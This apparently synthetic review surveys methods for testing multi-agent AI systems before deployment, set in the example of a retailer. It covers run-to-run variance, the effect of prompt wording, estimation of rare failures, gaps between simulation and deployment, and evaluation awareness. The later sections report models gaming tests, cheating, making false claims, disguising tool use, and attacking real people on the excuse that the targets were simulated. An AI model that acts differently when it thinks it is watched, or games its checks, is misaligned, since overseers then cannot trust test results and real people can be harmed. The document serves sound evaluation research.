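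Wiedmann and colleagues ran each of their configurations five times on four tasks. In 42% of cases, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. Among runs that made a serious attempt, 54% of the variation in scores came from differences between repeat runs of the same configuration. They conclude that five runs are enough, on average, to compare configurations. That is reasonable for comparing scores, but too few to show that failures are rare, because after five runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 45%.

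An agent's average score can stay stable across repeated evaluations while its results on individual cases change. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical evaluations of one coding agent. The overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 100, but 16 of the 32 cases passed in some evaluations and failed in others, and a risk analyst should examine those cases first.

Some agents are much more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent using the model Astra tried 50 computer tasks five times each. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never. On the 44 tasks it solved at least once, it failed twice in 220 attempts, or about 0.9%. That rate is low, but it is close to the 1% that the retailer wants to stay below.

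These four studies tested single agents. Ma and colleagues ran 12 multi-agent systems at least 20 times each and compared the calls between agents. Two runs of the same system had an average overlap of 0.86 in which agents called each other, but a similarity of only 0.65 in the sequence of calls. One system had a fixed speaking sequence and scored 1.0 on both measures. The sequence may matter a great deal to the retailer, because a pricing agent that acts after seeing the order has a chance to prevent the loss.

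### Small changes of wording

Reid and colleagues warn that a tester who changes the wording of a prompt is effectively testing a different agent. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much wording can matter in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when their instructions described their strategic personality plainly, and 23.0% of the time with a more descriptive version of the same personality. The difference is 75.2 percentage points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3), based on 30 runs of each version.

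Testing one agent would have underestimated the effect, because the same change of wording shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of only 27.1 points against four opponents that followed fixed rules. Interaction between two agents also amplified the effect for the Claude and Gemini models in the study, but reduced it for a DeepSeek model. The experiment is a simple game, and a richer description may suggest motives that a plain one doesn't, so the retailer shouldn't expect every edit to cause a shift this large.

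Prompt wording also had a large effect in *Read and Ignore* (2026), which observed agents in simulated public services. In an education scenario, 60% of one model's runs included a statement that it needed an instruction. With two other wordings of the prompt, the shares were 0% and 100%. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so the true rate behind the 60% could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 0% and 100%.

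Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, used ten models and about 11,150 question variants to test which kinds of change affect answers most. Paraphrases and synonyms led to inconsistent answers 19.7 percentage points more often than changes to order, formatting or irrelevant detail did. Without one model family, the difference was 11.1 points. The retailer would therefore learn more by rewording its instructions than by rearranging them.

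Changing one setting at a time can also mislead. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiments, more time raised the largest model's scores but lowered those of the two smaller ones. Testing only a handful of configurations could also suggest a pattern that disappears when more are tested, as the seven-model correlation between safety benchmarks did.

If the retailer will deploy one exact wording, it should use most of its runs to test that wording, because it needs that system's failure rate. Testing 10 or 20 rewordings is also useful because it shows how much the failure rate might change after a later edit. If the rate stays between 0.3% and 0.5% across the rewordings, a small edit may need only a short check, but if it ranges from 0.1% to 8%, every edit needs a new test.

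### Estimating very rare failures

Direct testing soon becomes impractical as failures get rarer. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, the retailer would need about three million runs without a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even one-in-a-billion failures matter when a billion people may be running agents.

One solution is importance sampling, which makes the failure more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering a model's internal activity to create a less safe version. Suppose the altered model is 200 times as likely as the original to produce certain harmful responses. Each of those responses then counts as 1/200 of a failure. Ten of them in 500 samples from the altered model would imply a rate of one in 10,000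 for the original. Sampling 500 responses directly from the original would have only a 5% chance of finding at least one.

This requires access to the model's internals and to the probability of each response under both versions. The altered model must also be able to fail in all the ways the original can. If the altered model never produces one type of harmful response, the estimate will be too low and the results won't show the error. Both studies estimate the failure probability for a fixed prompt, so they don't cover the chance that a user or another agent sends a more dangerous one.

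Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than an altered one. Their method regularly shifts sampling toward unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in failure, and uses weights to correct for the extra sampling. It chooses these responses using the model's internal activity, and a poor choice would make the method less efficient.

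*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another approach. It estimates how readily each query in a limited set produces a failure, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to forecast the worst cases among many more queries. This allows for different inputs, but the forecast depends on the later queries resembling the tested ones.

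These methods were designed for the responses of one model, while a run of the retailer's system contains many responses from three agents. The retailer could still apply splitting to whole runs. Suppose the pricing agent more than doubles the price in 20 of 1,000 runs. Engineers save the system's complete state at that point in each of the 20 runs, then continue each run 50 times with fresh random choices. If 50 of the 1,000 continuations end in a harmful order, the estimated rate of harmful orders is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%.

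This gives far more failures to study than 1,000 ordinary runs, which would be expected to produce only one. But the continuations come from only 20 starting points, so they provide much less information than 1,000 independent runs. The estimate also omits harmful orders that happen without a large price rise, such as one that follows a misread forecast. The retailer can look for those in the other 980 runs, but only through ordinary sampling.

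## Do results from simulation hold in deployment?

The retailer needs evidence from outside the simulation to apply a simulated failure rate to the real shop, and few researchers have collected any. The existing comparisons of simulation with deployment suggest that simulations are useful for finding failures and choosing between versions of a system, but that the failure rates they predict are often wrong.

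### What a simulation contains

A multi-agent simulation places real agents in simulated surroundings. Reid and colleagues list four parts. The environment is what the agents observe and change, which for the retailer is customers, suppliers and a warehouse. The agents should have the same models, instructions and tools as in deployment. The infrastructure, such as messages and shared databases, connects the agents, and the controls limit what they may do.

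*Factory-simulator* (2026) describes a simulated factory run by a planner, a buyer and a reviewer. One control filters out any decision the reviewer has rejected. It removed nothing in the four final runs, so those runs are no evidence that it works. In two year-long runs with the same settings, one factory ended with a profit but negative cash, and the other ended below its credit limit. The second factory could go below the limit because the limit blocked new purchases but not every payment. The retailer's spending cap could have a similar gap, which a simulation would reveal only if it copied the cap exactly.

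### How simplifications mislead

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) borrows a scheme from robotics. A simulation can differ from reality in what agents observe, which actions they can take, how the world responds and how success is scored. Most of the simplifications that Reid and colleagues warn about fit this scheme:

| Simplification | How the retailer might simplify | What the test could miss |
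|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools | The pricing agent can only set a price | In the shop it can also start a promotion, and may do so when stock has run out |
| Short time span | Each run covers two weeks | The consoles arrive in week three |
| Game-like task | Two agents divide 100 points | Agents that share points fairly may still fail to share a forecast |
| Tidy inputs | The forecast is a number in a labelled field | An agent misreads 10.5K on a bar chart as 105K |

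Using one model for every participant is another simplification. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) studied agents with different assigned personalities posting on a simulated social network. When two models ran the agents, the choice of model explained 10.2% of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts received. With four models it explained 31.7%, while the assigned personality explained only 5.6%. Part of the increase may be due to which four models the researchers chose. If the retailer's suppliers use agents built on other models, a simulation that runs every agent on one model can't show how the different models react to each other.

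Developers can remove some of a simulation's simplifications. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a benchmark in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. This second version added hostile suppliers and delayed deliveries, and it draws on lessons from real deployments.

A simulation can also give agents advantages that they will not have in deployment. In a well-known sandbox experiment, agents organised events and formed relationships without being explicitly programmed to. *Form Without Function* (2026) compares this with Moltbook, a live social network for agents, and finds a gap between what simulations had led people to expect and what happened there. The sandbox agents had been given goals, memory and social context, whereas Moltbook's agents had no lasting memory between sessions. The agents differed as well as the setting, so the comparison is not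 a clean test of whether simulation results hold in deployment.

### Why more detail can make calibration harder

Reid and colleagues point out that as a simulation becomes more complex, it can look more like a real business in general but become harder to match to a particular business.

Suppose the retailer has records of six past crazes. A simple simulation has one unknown number, how much sales fall when the price rises by 10%, and six crazes are enough for a rough estimate. A detailed simulation might have 20 unknown numbers, because it separates collectors from parents buying gifts, follows posts as they spread on TikTok and includes competitors who change their prices. Many combinations of those numbers would reproduce the six crazes equally well, yet one might predict 20 console sales at $350 and another 150, which would leave far fewer consoles unsold.

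The simple simulation could also be wrong, especially if the retailer has never raised a price by more than 20%. In either case, the retailer should leave one past craze out of the data used for fitting and check whether the simulation predicts it. The retailer should also run the agents under several combinations that fit the records and report the range of failure rates, instead of choosing the combination that looks most realistic.

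### Simulated customers

Many tests use a language model to play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice with the retail tasks of τ-bench and an agent built on GPT-4o. When only the model that played the customer changed, the agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to as much as 75.9%.

People then played the customers on 18 of the tasks. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. Its success rates with human and simulated customers differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points across six levels of difficulty. On tasks it had never completed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it had completed in three of five simulated attempts, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

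Some of this gap comes from how the researchers assigned difficulty. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time on average has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so the "hardest" tasks would probably have looked easier in a second set of simulated runs too. This effect can't explain why the gap was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points), because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results.

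*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a larger study on the same benchmark, compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, so the retailer can't expect a model upgrade to solve the problem. Participants in both studies were acting out written instructions, so a real customer who urgently needs a console for a child's birthday may behave even less like the simulation.

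Simulated users can be convincing in other settings. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared real and simulated users of coding agents and chose the simulated one as real in 46% of judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a simulated user that sounds real may still react wrongly. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a simulated user asked for a logo and a banner, then gave similar approval to an agent that delivered the files and one that delivered only prompts for making them. For the retailer, whether simulated customers stop buying at $350 therefore matters more than whether they sound human.

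Simulated colleagues may also be too agreeable. Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues (2026) used three software frameworks to simulate teams of three to nine people in *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks*. Disagreement and tension were rare in all three, even though some teams had been told to negotiate. The study compared the frameworks with each other, so it doesn't measure how far they depart from human teams. But a retailer that simulates its buyers and managers this way could easily see fewer arguments over a large order than its real staff would have.

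### From games to realistic tasks

Games are an easy way to test cooperation, and how agents play a well-chosen game might predict how they behave at work. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested this with 41 models. Each model played six games from behavioural economics. Agents built on the same model then worked in teams that analysed data and wrote a scientific report on a shared budget.

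The most consistent predictor was a game in which players take resources from a common pool to improve their own contributions. Models that took more from the pool later wrote less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports. Other games gave mixed results. For example, models that made more effort in a coordination game wrote more accurate but less complete reports.

The evidence is weaker than the study's narrow error ranges suggest. The regression uses 3,473 results, but these come from only 41 models, and each model's game scores are the same in all its results. The regression controls for each model's size, its scores on three benchmarks and whether it is a reasoning model, but treats any remaining differences between models as independent noise in each result, which makes the error ranges too narrow. Two almost identical games also had large and opposite estimated effects on quality,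 +0.65 and −0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. This often happens when two predictors carry nearly the same information, so neither estimate means much alone.

The "realistic" tasks were also simulations, with synthetic data and an artificial budget, so the study shows that behaviour in a simple simulation partly predicts behaviour in a more elaborate one. Changing the instructions did not reliably have the same effect in both. Prompting models to think about what others know made them more cooperative in the games, but in the science tasks it improved only completeness.

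The retailer could still use games to narrow a long list of models, since all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the science teams. But it could not calculate a rate of harmful orders from the scores.

### Comparing simulated and live systems

Few studies directly compare simulation with live use. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviewed 66 papers on language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Only four reported pilots, from three separate deployments, and none reported regular operation.

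The Brazilian bank Nubank has published one of the clearest comparisons. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) covers four versions of a customer service agent that the bank had already deployed. It compares 250 simulated conversations with each version with 1,000 real ones. An LLM judge scored both sets on the same five criteria. The simulation identified the best and worst versions but reversed the two in the middle. A simpler simulator ranked the best version last.

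The simulated and real scores correlated at 0.74. With only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The simulation also overstated the worst version's failure rate, at 55.6% compared with 43.7% in real conversations. Simulated customers wrote more than real ones, staying within 50 words in only 22.4% of conversations, compared with 89.0% for real customers.

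Nubank used the simulator to develop a new agent and then tested it on real customers. The share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old agent. This shows that the whole process can produce a better agent, but not that the right candidates were rejected in simulation, because the bank did not try the rejected ones on customers. The simulator also generated made-up results for many tool calls, so it could not reveal faults in the bank's own systems.

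A simulation can also be wrong about when an action takes effect. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) used real lights and a camera to repeat 240 smart-home tests that had passed in simulation. In 42 of them, the camera showed that the light had not yet changed when the test checked it, although every light eventually did. Similarly, if the retailer's website takes ten minutes to show a new price, the ordering agent may read the old price and order 400 consoles.

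Zhan and colleagues also ran a second simulator on many of the same cases. Whenever both simulators produced a verdict, the verdicts matched, and the tests that failed in the real home passed in both. Two simulators can agree because they share an assumption, just as two agents built on the same model can share an error. The problem also depended on the equipment. At two other sites, where devices confirmed each change before the software reported it, the reported state was never wrong.

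Both studies tested one agent at a time, so neither compared a simulated group of agents with the same group in live use, which is the comparison the retailer needs.

### OpenAI's forecasts

The most thorough test of prediction is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An LLM judge checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as fabricating facts or helping with violent crime. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that contained it. After the release, the same judge checked real conversations with the new model.

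The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The models recognised a test far less often than in ordinary evaluations, because the messages came from real users. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would become more or less common 84% of the time. For 13 of these cases, OpenAI also had a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. The simulation was right in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%), although 13 cases is a small sample. Three of the six misses were ties, because neither the old nor the new model produced extremist content in response to the difficult prompts.

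Predicted and actual rates also correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how well the simulation predicts, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and remain so from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates.

In a stricter comparison that Williams and colleagues had planned, the simulation did not beat that simple forecast overall. It did better on 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. The simulation would therefore be most useful when a new model behaves differently, but a developer can't know beforehand which rates will change.

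The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The previous model did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2, 21 times the forecast. The method was more useful for discovering this behaviour than for measuring it. When the researchers applied it to the earlier model that first showed calculator hacking, an automated search of the simulated replies found the problem.

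### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users of the new model send different messages. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue real conversations between users and GPT-5.4. Because these messages came from the new model's own users, any remaining difference from real use came from the environment.

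The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since corrected. The two kinds of error sometimes cancelled out, so an accurate forecast did not always mean both parts were right. This check also requires conversations with the new model, so a developer can do it only after release.

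Tools make the environment much harder to copy. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services, and a test must not let an unreleased model change live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent. A judge was shown a real and a simulated continuation and asked to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra help. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when that model could consult the original record, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

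This is encouraging, but the judge and the simulated tools both used GPT-5.4, so they may have had the same blind spots. Continuations can also look real and still have the wrong failure rate.

### What a multi-agent version would need

OpenAI's forecasts mostly concern one reply in a chat. The simulation stops after that reply, so the next message in the real conversation has no effect on the result. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, but a harmful order results from a series of messages and actions.

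To copy the method, the retailer would need records of complete runs by an earlier version of its agents. It would choose random points in those runs and restore the full state at each point, including every agent's memory, unread messages, shared files, stock and open orders. The new agents would then continue from there until the consoles had arrived and sold or failed to sell. After the first few steps, they would probably do something the old agents had not done. From then on, the records would not contain the responses of suppliers and customers to the new agents' actions, so the simulation would have to generate them.

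The retailer would also have trouble checking its forecast. OpenAI could compare its GPT-5.4 forecasts with about 700,000 conversations from two weeks, but the retailer has only 40 surges a year. At a failure rate of 0.4%, it would expect about one harmful order every six years. It could instead forecast more frequent events, such as price rises above 50% or orders that an employee stops, and compare those forecasts with its records every month.

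An organisation without suitable records can try using someone else's. When Williams and colleagues used public chat data from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private data, the average error grew only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Nobody has published a comparable collection of runs by retail agents.

### Multiplying by a safety factor

Reid and colleagues suggest using a safety factor, n, to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. If the failure rate in simulation is p, the organisation plans for p × n. The factor is larger for complex simulations and smaller for simple, well-checked ones. The retailer saw 4 harmful orders in 1,000 simulated surges, a rate of 0.4%. With n = 3, it would plan for 1.2%, which is over its limit of 1%.

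The rule breaks down when a simulation produces no failures, because zero times any number is zero. Thirty clean runs would then seem as reassuring as 3,000. OpenAI avoided zeros by adding half a failure to each count and one to each sample size, which would turn 30 clean runs into a rate of 1.6%. That is reasonable for scoring forecasts, but a risk claim needs a more cautious figure. The retailer can multiply the 95% upper confidence limit by n instead:

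| Simulated result | Observed rate × 3 | Upper limit × 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 30 runs | 0% | 29% |
| 0 failures in 1,000 runs | 0% | 0.9% |
| 4 failures in 1,000 runs | 1.2% | 2.7% |

This repair doesn't explain where the 3 came from. A safety factor has an empirical basis only if somebody has compared earlier forecasts with what happened. By a rough calculation from OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4, the actual rate was at most 2 times the forecast for 15 of the 20 misbehaviours, at most 4 times for 19, and about 21 times for the last one. To support a limit of 1%, the retailer would need about 600 clean runs with a safety factor of 2, 1,200 with a factor of 4 and 6,300 with a factor of 21.

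Those factors describe single chat replies, and there is no evidence that they would be large enough for three agents that trade for months. The retailer could start estimating its own factors from the monthly comparisons. If it predicted that employees would stop 5% of orders and they actually stopped 12%, the factor for that event would be 2.4. But a factor learned from frequent events may be wrong for rare ones.

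No factor can account for a failure that the simulation cannot produce. For example, if the simulated supplier never rations consoles, the simulation cannot produce the over-ordering that rationing causes. If suppliers ration consoles in 5% of real surges and 20% of those surges end in a harmful order, rationing alone would cause a harmful order in 1% of all surges, which is the retailer's whole limit. The retailer has to estimate this rate separately and add it to the total.

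## Do agents behave differently when they recognise a test?

Even a simulation that copies the shop closely can give the wrong failure rate if the agents can tell it is a simulation. Evaluation awareness is a model's stated or detectable recognition that it is probably being tested.

Suppose the retailer's agents recognise 900 of the 1,000 simulated surges as tests and place no harmful orders in them. In the other 100 surges they place four. The measured failure rate is 0.4%. In the real shop, where the agents wrongly suspect a test in only 5% of surges, the rate would be 3.8%. In general,

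measured rate = a × f₁ + (1 − a) × f₀

where a is the share of runs in which the agents suspect a test, f₁ is their failure rate in those runs and f₀ is their failure rate in the rest. In deployment, a is usually much smaller. More simulated runs would estimate the 0.4% more precisely without bringing it any closer to 3.8%.

There is no bias if f₁ and f₀ are equal. cheema (2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An analyst therefore needs to know how often agents suspect a test and how that suspicion changes their behaviour.

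### Telling, saying and acting

A model may be able to tell a test from real use without mentioning it, and mentioning a test does not necessarily change what the model does. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an evaluation, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the process that oversees the model.

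| Measure | Conventional tests | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an evaluation | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy recognised almost every test, but the researchers had asked it directly. The model doing the task may never have considered the question. The copy also relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork. A realistic test therefore only needs to be flagged as a test about as often as real use is.

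The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, found a much higher figure when it tested a newer model. In its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering a possibility is a looser criterion than stating it as a fact, which may explain some of the difference from GPT-5.2. The 96% figure doesn't measure how often the model acted on the thought.

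Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing whether models act on their awareness of a test. As cheema describes it, an investigator reviews each audit transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this threshold in 43% of transcripts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can use the 43% to correct a failure rate.

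Searching a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test will miss any suspicion the model doesn't write down. Anthropic described evaluation awareness in the earlier Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized", and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes. The problem may be growing, because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch an agent's undesirable actions are weakening.

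### Do the measures agree?

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of evaluation awareness on 37 open models. One experiment asked the models to separate test transcripts from real ones. The best model had a 71% chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 82% in an earlier study.

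Much of this ability came from recognising the prompt's format. When the researchers tested all four combinations of wording (benchmark or casual) and context (test or real), the best score fell to 62%. One Gemma model's score fell from 68% to 51%, and it classified nearly all benchmark-style prompts as tests, including those from real use.

A model can also contain information about whether it is being tested without using it. Simple classifiers that read models' internal activity still separated tests from real use almost perfectly after rewording had pushed the accuracy of the models' own answers below chance. However, Nayan and colleagues note from earlier work that such classifiers can also pick up format.

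Only one of the 15 correlations between the different measures was statistically significant: models that were better at recognising tests were less resistant to changes of framing. With at most 37 models, the study could have missed moderate correlations. The models were also small, mostly under 14 billion parameters. Still, the result is a good reason not to substitute one awareness score for another.

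A model's behaviour also varies with what it thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran 55 harmful requests 500 times each on the open model Qwen3-32B. The model complied 57.3% of the time when its reasoning suggested that the user was testing its abilities, and 25.2% of the time when its reasoning suggested a safety test. Its refusal rate was lowest, at 34.7%, when it mentioned no test. The researchers picked requests that produced unusually high awareness of being tested, so the study doesn't show how common each suspicion is elsewhere.

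The researchers then inserted remarks about a test into reasoning that had not mentioned one, and compliance changed. This should have shown how such remarks affect compliance, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. Remarks about safety tests increased compliance according to its results section, but increased refusals according to its discussion.

### Does suspicion change what agents do?

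*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on tasks in which a robot receives an innocent instruction in a hazardous scene. In one, the operator asks for a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. It presented each task in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other episodes.

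The correlation between suspecting a test and acting safely may partly reflect the setting. Models suspected a test in 19% of episodes that required a single answer and 6% of those with step-by-step control. They also acted unsafely less often in the single-answer episodes (21% versus 43%). If suspicion had no effect and every episode followed these averages, episodes with suspicion would still be unsafe about 5 percentage points less often. DeepSeek's unsafe rate varied far more between settings, from 2% in chat to 80% with the simulated arm, so the setting could explain more of its 15-point gap between episodes with and without suspicion.

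Models that suspected a test often behaved no differently. In one buffer episode, DeepSeek reasoned that the scene was a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct. It continued, "But the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. Alt concludes that awareness of being tested did not appear to influence outcomes systematically.

An experiment can separate the effect of suspecting a test from the effect of the setting by changing only what the model is told. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This is better evidence that suspicion changes behaviour than the correlation in *SayDo*, but it comes from one task, and peralice calls the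 work very tentative. The added sentence may also have worked as a warning that someone would check for cheating.

On a wider set of tasks designed to tempt models, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. But peralice found that Fable 5.2 seemed to make false claims and exploit weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. A low cheating rate on such tasks may therefore partly reflect skill at recognising them.

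Nayan and colleagues also varied the description of harmful requests for 35 models. Only 21 of 140 changes had a statistically significant effect on compliance. On average, compliance fell by 5.8 points when models were told that the situation was real and by 4.8 points when they were told that a grader would assess the answer. Both descriptions made the models more cautious, so they evidently did not behave one way in tests and another in real use.

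Agents can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so the supposed belief may have been more an excuse for attacking than the cause.

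A test can therefore overestimate a failure rate as well as underestimate it. The retailer's pricing agent might try a 250% price rise because it believes the customers are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because an agent in deployment may mistake real people for simulated ones and do the same harm.

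Better behaviour in a test is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

### What changes in a group?

All of these experiments tested one agent at a time, so they don't show how suspicion spreads between agents. A group offers more opportunities for suspicion to arise. If each of three agents independently recognises a test in 20% of runs, at least one of them does so in 49% of runs. If they always recognise it together, as copies of one model might, the figure stays at 20%. An agent that writes its suspicion in a message or a shared file can alert the others, and conformity bias could lead them to accept it even when it is wrong.

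One agent that suspects a test may be enough to hide a failure that requires several agents. The warehouse fills up only if the ordering agent buys 400 consoles and the pricing agent raises the price. If the pricing agent suspects a test and leaves the price at $100, the consoles sell, and the run counts as safe even though the ordering agent suspected nothing. It is therefore not enough to measure how often each agent recognises a test. The retailer should record for each run which agents mentioned a test, whether they told the others, and which agents acted afterwards.

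Engineers could also measure the effect of such a remark by running the same surges with and without a message from the forecasting agent that the craze might not be real, randomly choosing which runs include it. Any consistent difference in the other agents' orders and prices would come from the message.

Scripted counterparts are another likely sign of a test. A simulated supplier that always replies at once in the same words doesn't resemble a real one. Nubank's simulated customers wrote longer messages than its real customers. The problem is worse if the retailer tests one agent and replaces the other two with fixed replies, because any unexpected question from the ordering agent will get an answer that doesn't fit.

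### Remedies and what they leave uncertain

The most direct remedy is to make the test resemble real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations, all three awareness measures stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in production. This was a favourable case because the conversations came from GPT-5.2's own users, and a developer has no such conversations before releasing a model. Ordinary conversations also seldom contain the situations that lead to rare disasters.

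Tests of rare hazards have to be partly artificial, but they can introduce the hazard less abruptly. In early versions of *SayDo*, models that met a hazard immediately often suspected a test, so Alt placed one or two ordinary tasks before each hazardous one. The retailer could start each simulated craze after some weeks of ordinary trading. It could then ask a separate model to sort real logs from simulated ones and explain its choices, and use the explanations to find what still needs fixing. Even if that model can't tell the logs apart, the retailer's own agents may recognise the simulation because they see different information.

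Reporting failure rates separately for runs with and without expressed suspicion of a test takes little work and can reveal a serious problem, but it works badly when agents express suspicion in almost every run. If the agents mentioned a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 runs would remain, and zero failures in those 40 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 7.2%. The agents could also have suspected a test in some of those 40 runs without writing it down. The two groups of runs may differ in other ways too, as they did in *SayDo*, where strange surges were both more likely to arouse suspicion and harder to handle.

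Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to make it less likely to recognise a test. In a method called steering, they find a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use, then weaken it while the model works. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering made the model cooperate more with people who wanted to misuse it but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Ordinary tests may therefore have overstated the model's resistance to misuse.

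Steering can also change more than a model's awareness of being tested. Zhuang and Aranguri cite studies in which the patterns for awareness overlapped with those for the user's intentions, and in which unrelated patterns suppressed awareness just as effectively as the awareness patterns did. A steered model may therefore behave differently because the intervention disturbed something else. Researchers should at least compare steering with random interventions of the same strength.

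A figure such as "50% less awareness" is also ambiguous. Suppose a model suspects a test of its abilities in 50 runs and a test of its safety in another 50, and complies at the rates that Zhuang and Aranguri found, 57% and 25% respectively. Its average compliance across these runs is 41%. Steering that removes all of one kind of suspicion would halve awareness, but compliance in the remaining suspicious runs would be 25% if it removed suspicion about abilities and 57% if it removed suspicion about safety. Researchers should therefore report how behaviour changed and which kind of suspicion remained.

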